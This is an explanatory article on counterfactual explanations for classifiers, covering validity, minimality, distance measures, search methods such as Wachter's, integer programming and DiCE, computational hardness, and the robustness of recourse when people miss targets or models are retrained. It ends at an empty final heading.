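# Validity and minimality when an AI is asked which change would flip its decision

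## What is being asked when we ask which change would flip an AI's decision?

A counterfactual explanation accounts for an AI model's decision by giving a changed input on which the model would have decided differently. A refused loan applicant, a doctor or an auditor can ask for one, and anyone who uses a language model can now ask it for one in plain words. A good answer must be valid, meaning that the change does flip the decision, and should also be minimal, meaning that it alters nothing that could have stayed the same.

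Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, give a medical example. A model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 mmHg is at high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would have to be different for the model to predict low risk, and the model answers that a pressure of 110 would change the prediction. Suppose that, with everything else held fixed, the prediction switches to low risk at 110 and stays low below that. Then 110 is the best answer. An answer of 80 is also true, but the clinician learns little from it, because the switch could come almost anywhere between 80 and 135. An answer of 125 is false, because the model would still predict high risk, and a clinician who believed the answer might prescribe a drug too mild to change the prediction.

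The model is a classifier, a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes. Its inputs are tabular data, with one row per patient and one column per feature, such as age or cholesterol. Each possible row is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the decision boundary separates the points that get one decision from those that get the other. For this patient, when only blood pressure changes, the boundary is at 110.

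A counterfactual explanation is valid if the model, run on the changed input, gives the other decision. It is minimal if no smaller change, by a stated measure of distance, would have flipped the decision. If *f* is the model, *x* the original input, *y′* the other decision and *d* the distance, the ideal answer is the *x′* that minimises *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to the validity constraint *f*(*x′*) = *y′*.

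If a model answers consistently, one run is enough to show whether a proposed change is valid. Showing that the change is minimal takes far more checking, because no smaller change can flip the decision. Minimality also provides most of the information. A clinician who knows only that 110 is valid knows that the rating switches somewhere between 135 and 110. If she also knows that 110 is minimal, she knows that 111 and 134 would both have left the rating at high, and that no change to cholesterol that counts as smaller would have flipped it either.

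How small a change is depends on how one measures it. The crudest measure is the number of changed features, which computer scientists call the Hamming distance. By that count 110 and 80 are equally small, since both change only blood pressure. Changing few features is a separate property called sparsity, and a very sparse answer can still overshoot the boundary by a wide margin. Two further properties concern the world outside the model. A change is plausible if the resulting input looks like a case that could occur; *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) spells this out as feature values that are within the range of the dataset and do not register as outliers. A change is actionable if the person concerned could carry it out. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) gives the standard example of a borrower who can reduce their debt but not their age.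 Making a patient eight years younger is plausible, and might even be the smallest change that flips the rating, but nobody can act on it.

There may also be several smallest changes that flip a decision. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a classifier with three yes/no features, A, B and C, which outputs 1 if A and B both hold or if C holds, and 0 otherwise. If only A holds, the output is 0. Removing A doesn't change the output, but adding either B or C flips it. Both additions are valid and minimal, so an explanation that mentions only B leaves out an equally small change. Adding C is also more robust, because the output then stays at 1 whatever happens to A and B, whereas adding B works only while A still holds. An explanation could list every closest flip, but Ignatiev and colleagues point out that with realistic numbers of features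 the list can be exponentially long or even infinite.

### Where the demand for the smallest change comes from

Papers on counterfactual explanations often trace the idea to the philosopher David Lewis, who asked in the 1970s what makes a sentence like "if I had struck this match, it would have lit" true. His answer uses possible worlds, meaning ways things could have been. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true, roughly, when C holds in all the worlds most similar to ours where A happened. Only the most similar worlds count because an extra change can prevent the outcome. If I had struck the match in a room without oxygen, it would not have lit. The original sentence can still be true, because a world without oxygen in the room is less similar to ours than one where someone merely strikes the match.

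The idea translates directly to classifiers, with inputs in place of worlds and distance in place of similarity. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed the method for automated decisions and included the "closest possible world" in its notion of an ideal explanation.

However, Lewis's theory gives less support to minimality than the citations suggest. It determines whether a counterfactual is true once the "if" part is given, and it counts "if his pressure had been 80, the model would have predicted low risk" as true. It counts "if his pressure had been lower, the model would have predicted low risk" as false, because in the nearest worlds with a lower pressure, the pressure is 134 and the model still doesn't predict low risk. Minimality comes in because the clinician starts with the decision she wants to hear about and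 looks for the nearest world where the model makes it. That is a sensible way to choose among many true counterfactuals, but the choice needs a reason beyond the logic of counterfactuals.

Similarity is also less clear-cut than a distance formula suggests. In an example quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, W. V. Quine imagined Julius Caesar as the commander in the Korean War. We could say with equal justification that Caesar would have dropped the atom bomb or that he would have used catapults. Lewis concluded that context, including the speaker's purposes, decides which worlds count as close. Kment, in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, accepts that closeness comes from weighting different respects of similarity, but offers counterexamples to Lewis's weights. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that the choice of an ordering has ethical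 consequences. For a classifier, someone has to put the weights into a formula, deciding for example how many years of age count as much as ten points of blood pressure, and those weights determine which change is "smallest".

Psychology provides a second line of support. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things and found that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since the heat explains both. An answer needs to cover only the difference between fact and foil, which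 keeps it short. An explanation of why an image was labeled "beetle" rather than "spider" need only mention the six legs and can leave out the wings and eyes.

Strictly, a foil is a different outcome, and a counterfactual input is a different cause. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that people often conflate explanations based on foils with those based on counterfactual inputs, and that the distinction blurs for yes/no decisions, where the only alternative to a refusal is an approval.

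The psychological evidence supports short explanations better than it supports numerically smallest ones. Miller describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which participants read about a Mr Jones who dies in a car crash on his way home, and then completed a sentence beginning "if only". They tended to undo his route when it was unusual, and his early departure when he left early but took his usual route, rather than simply picking the least probable event. In a later study by Vittorio Girotto and colleagues, a Mr Bianchi gets home late and finds his wife unconscious, after a stop at a bar and three delays he could not help. Participants overwhelmingly undid the stop at the bar. People seem to choose abnormal or controllable events, and a distance formula that measures only the size of a change will not pick those out.

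### Three uses for the answer

Wachter and colleagues say that a person subject to a decision might use an explanation to understand the decision, contest it, or change something to get a better decision next time. What counts as a small change depends on which of these the person wants to do.

A clinician who wants to understand the model needs a small change to its input, because an input just past the decision boundary shows where the boundary is. It doesn't matter to her whether the patient could make the change. If the smallest change that flips the decision is lowering the patient's age from 60 to 52, she learns something about how the model treats age.

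People who receive an unfavourable decision are usually interested in recourse, a set of actions by which they can turn it into a favourable one. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes Mario, a 38-year-old homeowner whose application for a renovation loan is rejected. He might ask which factors led to the rejection and what he can do about it. For the second question, a "small" change is one that takes little effort, money or time, which may have little to do with distance between rows in a table. This question also takes more knowledge to answer. According to *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), explaining a rejection rests on fewer assumptions than recommending actions, because actions affect one another and a recommendation has to model those effects. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of somebody who raises their income by changing career,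 which alters other things about them that the model also takes into account. The counterfactual result depended on all other variables staying constant, and they did not. The flip that works only while A stays in place can fail for the same reason.

An applicant who wants to contest a decision because she suspects an error in her file needs to know which few entries to check. Sparsity, meaning that few entries change, therefore matters more to her than the size of each change. If the explanation points to low income and the bank has recorded her income wrongly, she has grounds to contest the decision.

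An auditor looking for discrimination may have no use for the smallest change. Suppose that recording the patient as a woman would flip the risk rating, and that lowering his blood pressure by two points would flip it too. A method that returns only the nearest flip might report the blood pressure, and the auditor would not learn that changing the recorded sex also flips the rating. Filtering for actionability makes this worse because it removes features such as sex and age, which discrimination cases tend to be about. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) make a similar distinction in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*. They argue that explanations for contesting a decision should be more complete and true to the model, while advice on recourse should be more selective and true to the real-world process that the model tries to predict.

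### Flipping the prediction without changing the world

A counterfactual explanation describes the model's behaviour. Wachter and colleagues state that these explanations concern what a system believes, which "need not reflect reality". They give the example of a person who trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. It may be true that she would trust him less if he had another star sign, but that is a fact only about her.

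König and colleagues show how the gap can cause harm. A hospital wants to keep out visitors who probably have Covid, and a model predicts infection partly from symptoms. A flagged visitor takes cough drops, the symptoms fade, and the prediction flips. The explanation "without the cough you would have been let in" was valid and perhaps minimal, but the visitor is as infectious as before. König and colleagues call the flipped prediction *acceptance* and a change in the underlying state *improvement*. Cough drops lead only to acceptance, whereas getting vaccinated could lead to improvement.

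The heart-disease case has the same structure. Mayne and colleagues had language models use age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol to predict whether a person has coronary heart disease. A tablet that lowers a patient's blood pressure to 110 may change the prediction by the evening without clearing his arteries. Lower blood pressure may well be good for him, but the evidence for that comes from medicine, not from the model's decision boundary.

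The cough-drop answer is valuable to an auditor because it exposes a model that relies on something visitors can easily mask. As advice, König and colleagues argue, it is poor for both the institution and the people who follow it. An institution that promises to honour it commits itself to decisions it knows to be wrong. Without such a promise, people may work to meet the condition and then find that doing so no longer changes the decision because the model has been retrained. Making the model depend less on symptoms may reduce its accuracy, since features that people can game are often highly predictive. König and colleagues prefer to change the advice, recommending only actions likely to improve the real state of affairs, which requires knowing what causes what. They do allow that gaming a model can be justified when the model serves a morally questionable purpose.

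### Searching for the answer, or asking the model to write it

One way to get a counterfactual explanation is to ask the language model that made the decision. Its reply is called a self-generated counterfactual. If the model answers "110", it is predicting how it would decide for a patient with a pressure of 110, and that prediction can be wrong because nobody has yet run the model on such a patient. To check these predictions, Mayne and colleagues gave the model the changed input in a new conversation, without its first decision or the request for an explanation, since the earlier decision could sway the new one. They found that the models' answers were mostly valid, meaning that they flipped the decision, but the changes were far larger than necessary. When the prompt asked for the smallest possible change, the changes were mostly too small to flip the decision.

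The other way is to search. A program proposes changed inputs, runs the model on each and keeps those that flip the decision. For a film review, it might replace "terrible" with "great" and check whether the verdict changes. A change found this way is valid by construction, at least for the model as it was during the search, but how small it is depends on how thoroughly the program searched. Search also provides a way to check whether the changes a model proposes itself are minimal. One extra run can show that 80 flips the rating, but showing that 80 is thirty points further than necessary requires finding that 110 flips it too.

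## How is the smallest flipping change found when the model can be searched?

A search program needs a model it can run, a set of changes it may try and a distance measure for ranking them. Suppose a bank gives each applicant a score of 2 × income (in thousands of dollars) + 5 × years in the current job − 3 × open debts, and approves anyone with at least 100. One applicant earns $40,000, has been in her job for two years and has four open debts. She scores 80 + 10 − 12 = 78, so the bank refuses her.

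She is 22 points short. An extra $11,000 of income adds 22 points, and five more years in the job add 25. Clearing all four debts adds only 12, so she would also need $5,000 more income. All three changes are valid, and which is smallest depends on the distance measure.

### Measuring the change

The number of changed features can't separate the raise from the five years, since each changes one feature. A finer distance has to add dollars to years and debts, so it needs a common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results:

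*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD of income is the median distance of applicants' incomes from the median income. Measured against the MAD, a change is small if it is small compared with the ordinary differences between people. Minimising the sum of absolute changes, known as the L1 norm, tends to leave most features alone, whereas minimising the sum of squared changes tends to spread small adjustments over all of them.

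Gower's distance, which Mayne and colleagues use to judge language models, divides each change by the feature's range (its largest value minus its smallest) and averages over the *p* features:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = (1/*p*) Σ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / (maxₖ − minₖ)

A categorical feature such as home ownership adds 0 if it stays the same and 1 if it changes, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose that income (in thousands) has a range of 100 and a MAD of 8, years a range of 20 and a MAD of 6, and debts a range of 10 and a MAD of 2. The three changes then compare as follows.

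| Change | Features changed | Gower's distance | L1 distance divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11,000 more income | 1 | 0.037 | 1.38 |
| Five more years in the job | 1 | 0.083 | 0.83 |
| No debts and $5,000 more income | 2 | 0.15 | 2.63 |

Gower's distance ranks the raise first, while the MAD-weighted distance ranks the five years first. A few very high earners stretch the range of incomes, which makes any raise look small under Gower's distance, but they hardly affect the MAD. However, if more than half the applicants had no open debts, the MAD of debts would be zero and the MAD-weighted formula would divide by zero.

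Five years is the smallest of these three changes, but adding four years and $1,000 of income is smaller still, with a MAD-weighted distance of 0.79, and also adds 22 points. Someone comparing a few obvious changes by hand would probably miss that combination.

A badly scaled distance can produce absurd answers. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then searched for inputs that would get an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search raised one student's grade-point average from 2.7 to 8.4, because grade points are numerically much smaller than exam scores. With the MAD-weighted distance, it kept the grade-point average unchanged and raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

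Other programs combine several measures. *GeCo* (2021) combines the number of changed features, the average change and the largest change, while *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) averages Gower's distance with the share of features changed. None of these formulas accounts for effort. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot with 20 crowd-workers and a two-day study that presented 41 people with realistic credit applications. They argue for fitting the measure to the individual, since a designer and an applicant may disagree about which changes are hard.

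### Turning the requirement into a penalty

The ideal answer minimises distance subject to a flipped decision. That is awkward to compute directly, because a decision flips all at once and gives a program no hint that it is getting warmer. Wachter and colleagues use the model's numerical score instead, and replace the strict requirement with a penalty for missing a target score *y′*:

minimise over *x′*, while raising λ: λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

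The penalty favours answers that score close to the target, the distance favours answers close to the original input, and the weight λ sets the balance. Suppose the program can change only the loan applicant's years in the job, by *t* years with fractions allowed, and the target score is 100. With the MAD-weighted distance, it minimises λ(22 − 5*t*)² + *t*/6. Setting the derivative to zero gives 22 − 5*t* = 1/(60λ), so the best answer scores 1/(60λ) points below the target. At λ = 0.01 the shortfall is 1.7 points, and the bank would still refuse her. At λ = 1 it is under 0.02 points. If λ is below about 0.0008, the best answer is to change nothing.

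A low λ gives answers that are close to the original input but do not flip the decision. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the prediction is close enough to the target. Even then, an answer just short of a hard threshold is invalid, so someone must run the model on the final input to check that the decision flips. If λ starts very large, distance has little effect on the search, which may settle on a valid input that is far from the original.

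The program minimises the total by gradient descent. It works out which tiny adjustments would reduce the total, makes them, and repeats. This requires a model whose score changes smoothly with its inputs, as a neural network's does. The search can also end at a local minimum, where every tiny step increases the total although a lower total exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result, which helps but doesn't prove that the change found is the smallest.

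### Exact answers for linear models

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, get that proof for models that, like the loan rule, add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. They write the search as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For the loan applicant it would go like this:

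1. List the allowed changes to each feature, such as income up by $1,000, $2,000 and so on, or debts down by one, two, three or four, and work out the cost of each.
2. Give every listed change a switch that is either 0 or 1, and require exactly one choice per feature, with "no change" among the options.
3. Require the chosen changes to add at least 22 points.
4. Hand the problem to a solver, which looks for the switches with the lowest total cost.

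To avoid trying every combination, the solver divides them into groups, calculates a lower bound on the size of the changes in each group, and discards a group if it has already found a smaller change that flips the decision. When no groups remain, the smallest flipping change found is the minimum for the changes listed. In experiments by Ustun and colleagues, this took less than a tenth of a second per person.

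The solver can also prove that no answer exists. If the applicant could change only her debts, she could reach at most 90 points, and the integer program would have no solution. A gradient search would fail too, but its failure would not show whether recourse was impossible or the search had missed it. To give people a choice, Ustun and colleagues solve the program, forbid the combination of features just used, and solve it again. They call the resulting list of changes a *flipset*.

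In the audits, the cost of an action is the largest shift, in population percentiles, that it requires in any one feature. A minimum cost of 0.25 therefore means a person must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. One audit covered 30,000 credit-card customers and a series of models that differed in how strongly training pushed them to use few features. A stronger push barely affected accuracy, but it nearly doubled the median cost of recourse, from 0.20 to 0.39, and left some people with no recourse. The cause was a feature recording whether a customer had *ever* defaulted, which nobody can undo.

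Another audit used a model trained without anyone under 35. The median cost for young adults was 0.66, against 0.14 under a model trained on everyone. An auditor can attribute such a gap to the model only because the costs are true minima. With a weaker search, part of the gap might come from lower-cost changes that the search missed.

### Why constraints can only lengthen the change

Ustun and colleagues build actionability into the list of allowed changes, which has no entries for age and only increases for education. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, write the general problem with two sets of constraints, one for actions the person can take and one for plausible inputs.

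Each constraint removes candidate changes, so it can raise the minimum distance but never lower it. If the loan applicant can't raise her income, the minimum on Gower's distance rises from 0.037 to 0.083. A ban on changing her debts would leave it at 0.037, because the smallest change doesn't involve them.

Programs that use gradient descent often add plausibility as a penalty instead. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) defines *closeness* to the data as the average distance from the proposed input to its nearest neighbours in the training data. A program can add a multiple of this distance to the total it minimises. It may still choose an implausible input if that input is close enough to the original, because the penalty doesn't rule any inputs out. With or without the penalty, any valid answer is at least as far from the original as the smallest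 flipping change.

Some constraints only keep the input meaningful. In the law-school data, race is recorded as 0 or 1, but Wachter and colleagues' program returned fractions and negative numbers for it. They fixed the value at 0 in one run and at 1 in another, then kept the answer closer to the original input.

Whether a valid answer is too large depends on its excess distance, which is how much further it moves the input than the smallest valid change does. For the loan applicant, "five more years" has an excess of about 0.047 on Gower's distance if her income can change, and zero if it can't. It is unfair to call an answer too large by comparing it with a minimum that breaks a constraint the answer had to respect.

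### Several answers at once

The smallest change may be one that the applicant cannot or will not make. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, present a program called DiCE that returns a set of different answers. It adjusts all of them together by gradient descent to minimise

average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the original − λ₂ × diversity.

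Diversity is the determinant of a table with one row and one column per answer. The entry for any two answers is 1/(1 + the distance between them). For two answers at distance *D*, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + *D*)². This is 0 if the answers are identical and 0.75 if they are one unit apart, so the program scores higher on diversity when it spreads them out.

To keep changes small, DiCE uses a hinge loss for its "miss" term. Squared error would keep pulling the answer towards an approval probability of 100% long after the decision has flipped, whereas the hinge loss falls to zero once the model's output passes a fixed threshold. That threshold is a probability of about 73% under DiCE's formula, which leaves a margin beyond the decision boundary that can help if the model later changes. DiCE then undoes small changes to numerical features one by one for as long as the decision stays flipped,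 so that the final answer changes fewer features.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about income, credit and bail. Nearly all its answers were valid and distinct, even when it was asked for ten. Versions without the diversity term returned more duplicates or failures when asked for more answers, but their answers were closer to the original input. Mothilal and colleagues regard this trade-off as inherent.

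The extra distance can help an auditor looking for discrimination. For one defendant whom the model would have refused bail, DiCE's answers included being Caucasian, and being charged with a misdemeanour instead of a felony.

### Counting what an action sets off

Every method so far assumes that changing one feature leaves the others unchanged. Karimi and colleagues show what this misses with the example of a lender that approves a loan if salary + 5 × bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches $200,000. The nearest approved input has $5,000 more in the bank. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance. The total then rises by $10,000 + 5 × $3,000 = $25,000, exactly enough for approval.

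To calculate such effects, they use a causal model, a set of equations stating how each feature depends on others. Here the balance is 0.3 × salary plus whatever is particular to the person. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out the personal part from the data: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = $2,500.
2. Set the salary to its new value, $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it: the balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

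The program then looks for the smallest action whose consequences flip the decision. After scaling by each feature's range, the raise is about half the size of the $5,000 deposit, although it leaves the applicant further from where she started. The raise comes out smaller because the program counts only the raise itself, not the increase in savings that follows from it.

A change can also fail because of its side effects. If the applicant at the first bank gets her $11,000 raise by moving to a new employer, her years in the job drop from two to zero and her score is 2 × 51 + 0 − 12 = 90. The raise then no longer flips the decision, and she would need to earn $56,000.

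For 50 people with unfavourable predictions in a German credit dataset, Karimi and colleagues found that recommendations based on the nearest input required on average 39% more effort than their own under one type of model and 65% more under another. They fitted the causal equations themselves, to a diagram with only four features, and used the same equations to work out both the actions and their effects. The figures therefore show the benefit of having a correct causal model, which a lender rarely has. Wachter and colleagues had defended not using causal models, partly because accurate ones are so hard to build. They also pointed out that a person checking her file for mistakes can reasonably treat the entries as independent, since a clerk who mistypes her salary doesn't alter her savings.

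### How hard the search can get

The smallest flipping change is easy to find for linear models. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how the difficulty depends on the type of model. For models with yes/no features, they asked whether flipping at most *k* features can change the output.

For a linear model, a program can rank the features by how far each flip moves the score towards the other decision, flip the top *k* and look at the result. For a decision tree, it can work upwards from the leaves, noting at each branching point the fewest flips that lead to a leaf with the other decision. The time for either method grows only as a polynomial in the size of the model, which computer scientists count as efficient. (The ranking trick needs every flip to cost the same. With unequal costs and whole-number steps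 the best combination can be less obvious, which is why Ustun and colleagues need a solver.)

For neural networks, deciding whether any change within a given size flips the decision is NP-complete. Checking a proposed change is quick, but no algorithm can find one in polynomial time in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false. The problem is this hard even for networks with only a few layers.

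A model can be hard to search even when it is built from models that are easy to search. With a single decision tree, a program can find the nearest point in each leaf that would flip the decision, then pick the closest. *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (2023) notes that a tree rarely has more than several hundred leaves. For a forest, which combines the outputs of many trees, the problem is NP-hard. One shortcut is to solve for each tree separately and test the results on the whole forest. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) explains that this may find nothing, because a change that flips one tree can alter the outputs of others.

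The difficulty of finding the smallest change can depend on how distance is measured. A nearest-neighbour classifier decides by a vote among the *k* stored cases most similar to the input. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) prove that for a fixed *k* the smallest change can be found in polynomial time under ordinary straight-line distance, but that the problem is NP-complete under the L1 distance or a count of changed features. In one of their examples, a classifier trained on handwritten digits classifies an image as a 4, and changing 13 of the image's 784 pixels changes the classification to a 9.

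Requiring inputs to be plausible can also make an easy problem hard. *Hard to Explain* (2024) adds a test that every proposed input must pass to count as realistic. If the test is a neural network, finding the smallest change becomes NP-complete even for a linear model.

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) prove in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that even a nearly smallest change is hard to compute in general. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best value of the penalty formula. The theorem covers neural networks with one hidden layer, forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. A neural network, for example, can encode a logical puzzle, and finding any input that flips its output may then require solving the puzzle.

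These theorems concern the worst case, and mostly yes/no features. Real models are often easier to search. For nearest-neighbour classifiers with *k* = 1, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and their co-authors used standard solvers to compute explanations in under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of cases, including for problems that are NP-hard. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021) finds true minima for forests with a similar kind of solver. For gradient methods on continuous features, Artelt and colleagues say it remains unclear how close the answers are to optimal. They suggest that researchers aim for an answer with reasonable properties instead of insisting on the closest one. That seems right for advice to an applicant, but less so for an audit like Ustun's, because the minimum is what the audit reports.

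### How the methods compare

Researchers usually test their new methods on data, models and measures they choose themselves, so published rankings are hard to trust. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) implemented 14 methods, ran them under the same conditions on 18 datasets, and found that none was best on everything.

Most methods that explain individual decisions reached perfect validity. CADEX, which adapts a technique for fooling neural networks, gave the closest answers, but they tended to look less like real cases. Its validity was also only moderate on data that mix numbers and categories. SACE builds its answers from existing cases, and these were the most realistic but also among the most distant. DiCE changed the fewest features. Running times ranged from under a second for the method of Wachter and colleagues to more than 470 seconds for the slowest. AReS, which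 looks for one fixed change to recommend to a whole population, was valid for only 17% of people on a census dataset.

The choice of method affects what a person is told. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that even very similar methods return significantly different answers, and that researchers have no clear guidelines for judging them beyond checking validity. It suggests running several good methods and letting people choose among the results.

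Furman and colleagues compare the 14 methods' distances with one another. This shows which method finds the smallest change, but that change may still be larger than the true minimum, and most of the methods don't guarantee finding the minimum. When there are few enough possible inputs, the true minimum is easy to find by checking them all. If incomes at the invented bank come in whole thousands from 0 to 100, years from 0 to 20 and debts from 0 to 10, there are 23,331 possible applicants, and a laptop can score them all in about a second.

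## Why can the smallest change be the wrong one to hand over?

A minimal change stops at the decision boundary, because going further would make it larger than necessary. For the loan applicant who is 22 points short, a raise to $51,000 brings her score to exactly 100, the lowest score the bank approves. If she ends up with $50,900, or the bank raises its threshold to 101, it will refuse her again. A change that goes further past the boundary leaves some margin for such surprises, but it is no longer the smallest.

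### When people miss the target

People rarely carry out advice exactly. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of somebody who needs a $500 raise and gets a promotion worth $505, or one worth $499.95. To find out how often such errors undo a flipped decision, Pawelczyk and colleagues assume that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on zero.

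Suppose the loan applicant aims for an income *m* dollars above the required $51,000, and misses her target by an error with standard deviation *s*. The bank refuses her if the error is below −*m*, which happens with probability

P(error < −*m*) = Φ(−*m*/*s*) = 1 − Φ(*m*/*s*),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If *s* is $2,000, she lands within $2,000 of her target about two-thirds of the time, and her chances are as follows.

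| Target income | Margin | Raise, compared with the minimal $11,000 | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $51,000 | $0 | the same | 50% |
| $53,000 | $2,000 | 18% larger | 16% |
| $55,000 | $4,000 | 36% larger | 2% |
| $57,000 | $6,000 | 55% larger | 0.1% |

With no margin, the advice fails half the time, however small *s* is, because she is as likely to fall short as to overshoot. The first $2,000 of margin cuts the chance of failure by 34 percentage points, the next $2,000 by 14, and the third by only 2. If she can accept a failure rate of *r*, she needs a margin of *s*Φ⁻¹(1 − *r*), or about $4,650 for a rate of 1%.

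Some answers happen to leave a margin. Four more years in the job plus $1,000 of income scores exactly 100. Five more years is a slightly larger change on the MAD-weighted distance but scores 103, so the applicant could take on another debt, which lowers the score by three points, and still get the loan.

Pawelczyk and colleagues built a program, PROBE, that lets people choose a failure rate and then looks for a nearby input that meets it. They tested it on three datasets about income, reoffending and credit, with features scaled from 0 to 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Wachter and colleagues' method gave answers that failed 43% to 50% of the time. With a target of 35%, PROBE's answers failed 24% to 35% of the time, but its changes were on average 1.2 to 4.8 times as large. Few applicants would be happy with advice that fails one time in three, and a stricter target would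 require even larger changes.

The 50% figure depends on people acting once, without checking the result before they reapply. An applicant who can read her payslip first can wait until her pay reaches $51,000. The formula fits better when she can't check the value the bank will use, such as a credit score that another company calculates.

The bank may also have been wrong about her starting point. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) requires an action to work for every plausible version of the person. If the income on file could be off by $3,000 in either direction, the advice must work even if she really earns $37,000, so the raise has to be $14,000.

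### When the model changes

A lender may retrain its model while an applicant is still working towards her raise. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) measured how much advice still works after retraining. They trained a model and, for each person who received an unfavourable decision, computed a change that would flip it. They then trained a second model of the same type on different data and ran it on the changed inputs.

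One test used bail records from 1978 for the first model and from 1980 for the second. With logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, 98% of the answers from Wachter's method and 97% of those from Ustun's no longer flipped the decision under the second model. Both models were about 95% accurate, so accuracy on real defendants is evidently a poor guide to how a model treats invented inputs right next to the boundary. With boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, fewer than 1% of the answers failed.

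Results varied just as much in the other tests. When the first model was trained on data from students in Jordan and the second on data from students in Kuwait, between 30% and 100% of the answers from Wachter's method failed, depending on the type of model. When the second model was trained on a corrected version of the same German credit data, between 0% and 37% failed. Using a causal model didn't reliably help, since in one case 96% of the causal recommendations failed.

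Rawal and colleagues also argue mathematically that smaller changes are more likely to fail. In their simplest case, the boundary moves a distance δ away from the applicants, and the margins by which the answers cleared the old boundary follow an exponential distribution with mean μ. The share of answers that fail is then 1 − e^(−δ/μ). If the required income rises by $1,000, 63% of answers fail when the average margin is $1,000, and 22% fail when it is $4,000. If the boundary moves towards the applicants instead, no answers fail, which may partly explain why the experimental results vary so much.

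Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, designed a search method, ROAR, that prepares for the worst model within a set Δ of possible changes:

minimise over *x′*: max over δ in Δ of ℓ(*f*_δ(*x′*), approve) + λ*d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *f*_δ is the changed model and ℓ is a penalty for missing approval. The program repeatedly finds the allowed model change that most damages the current proposal, then adjusts the proposal to account for it. Suppose the bank might cut the weight on income from 2 to 1.9. An income of $51,000 would then score only 94.9, so the applicant should aim for about $53,700.

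With logistic regression on data about small-business loans in California, 98% of the changes ROAR suggested still flipped the decision after the model was retrained on data from a different period, compared with 31% for Wachter's method and 16% for Ustun's. ROAR's changes were slightly smaller than Wachter's and about twice the size of Ustun's. On the corrected German credit data, 94% of ROAR's changes still flipped the decision, compared with 54% of Wachter's, but ROAR's were three times as large. When the new model was trained on data from a different Portuguese school, a third of ROAR's changes no longer flipped the decision.

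ROAR did worse with neural networks, which it replaces with a linear approximation near the applicant. On the German credit data, only 78% of its answers flipped the original network's decision, and preparing for future models is not much use to an applicant if the current one still refuses her. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) reports that ROAR's changes were up to 30 times as large as those of the paper's own rival method. For one neural network, ROAR's average change was larger than the distance between the two most dissimilar people in the dataset.

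Later papers try to get robustness with smaller changes. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) returns to ROAR's worst-case problem because ROAR's procedure doesn't guarantee the best solution. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) looks for inputs that resemble the data and proves that they stay valid under model changes of a stated size. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains an ensemble of acceptable models and steers the search towards inputs on which they agree.

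### When equally good models disagree

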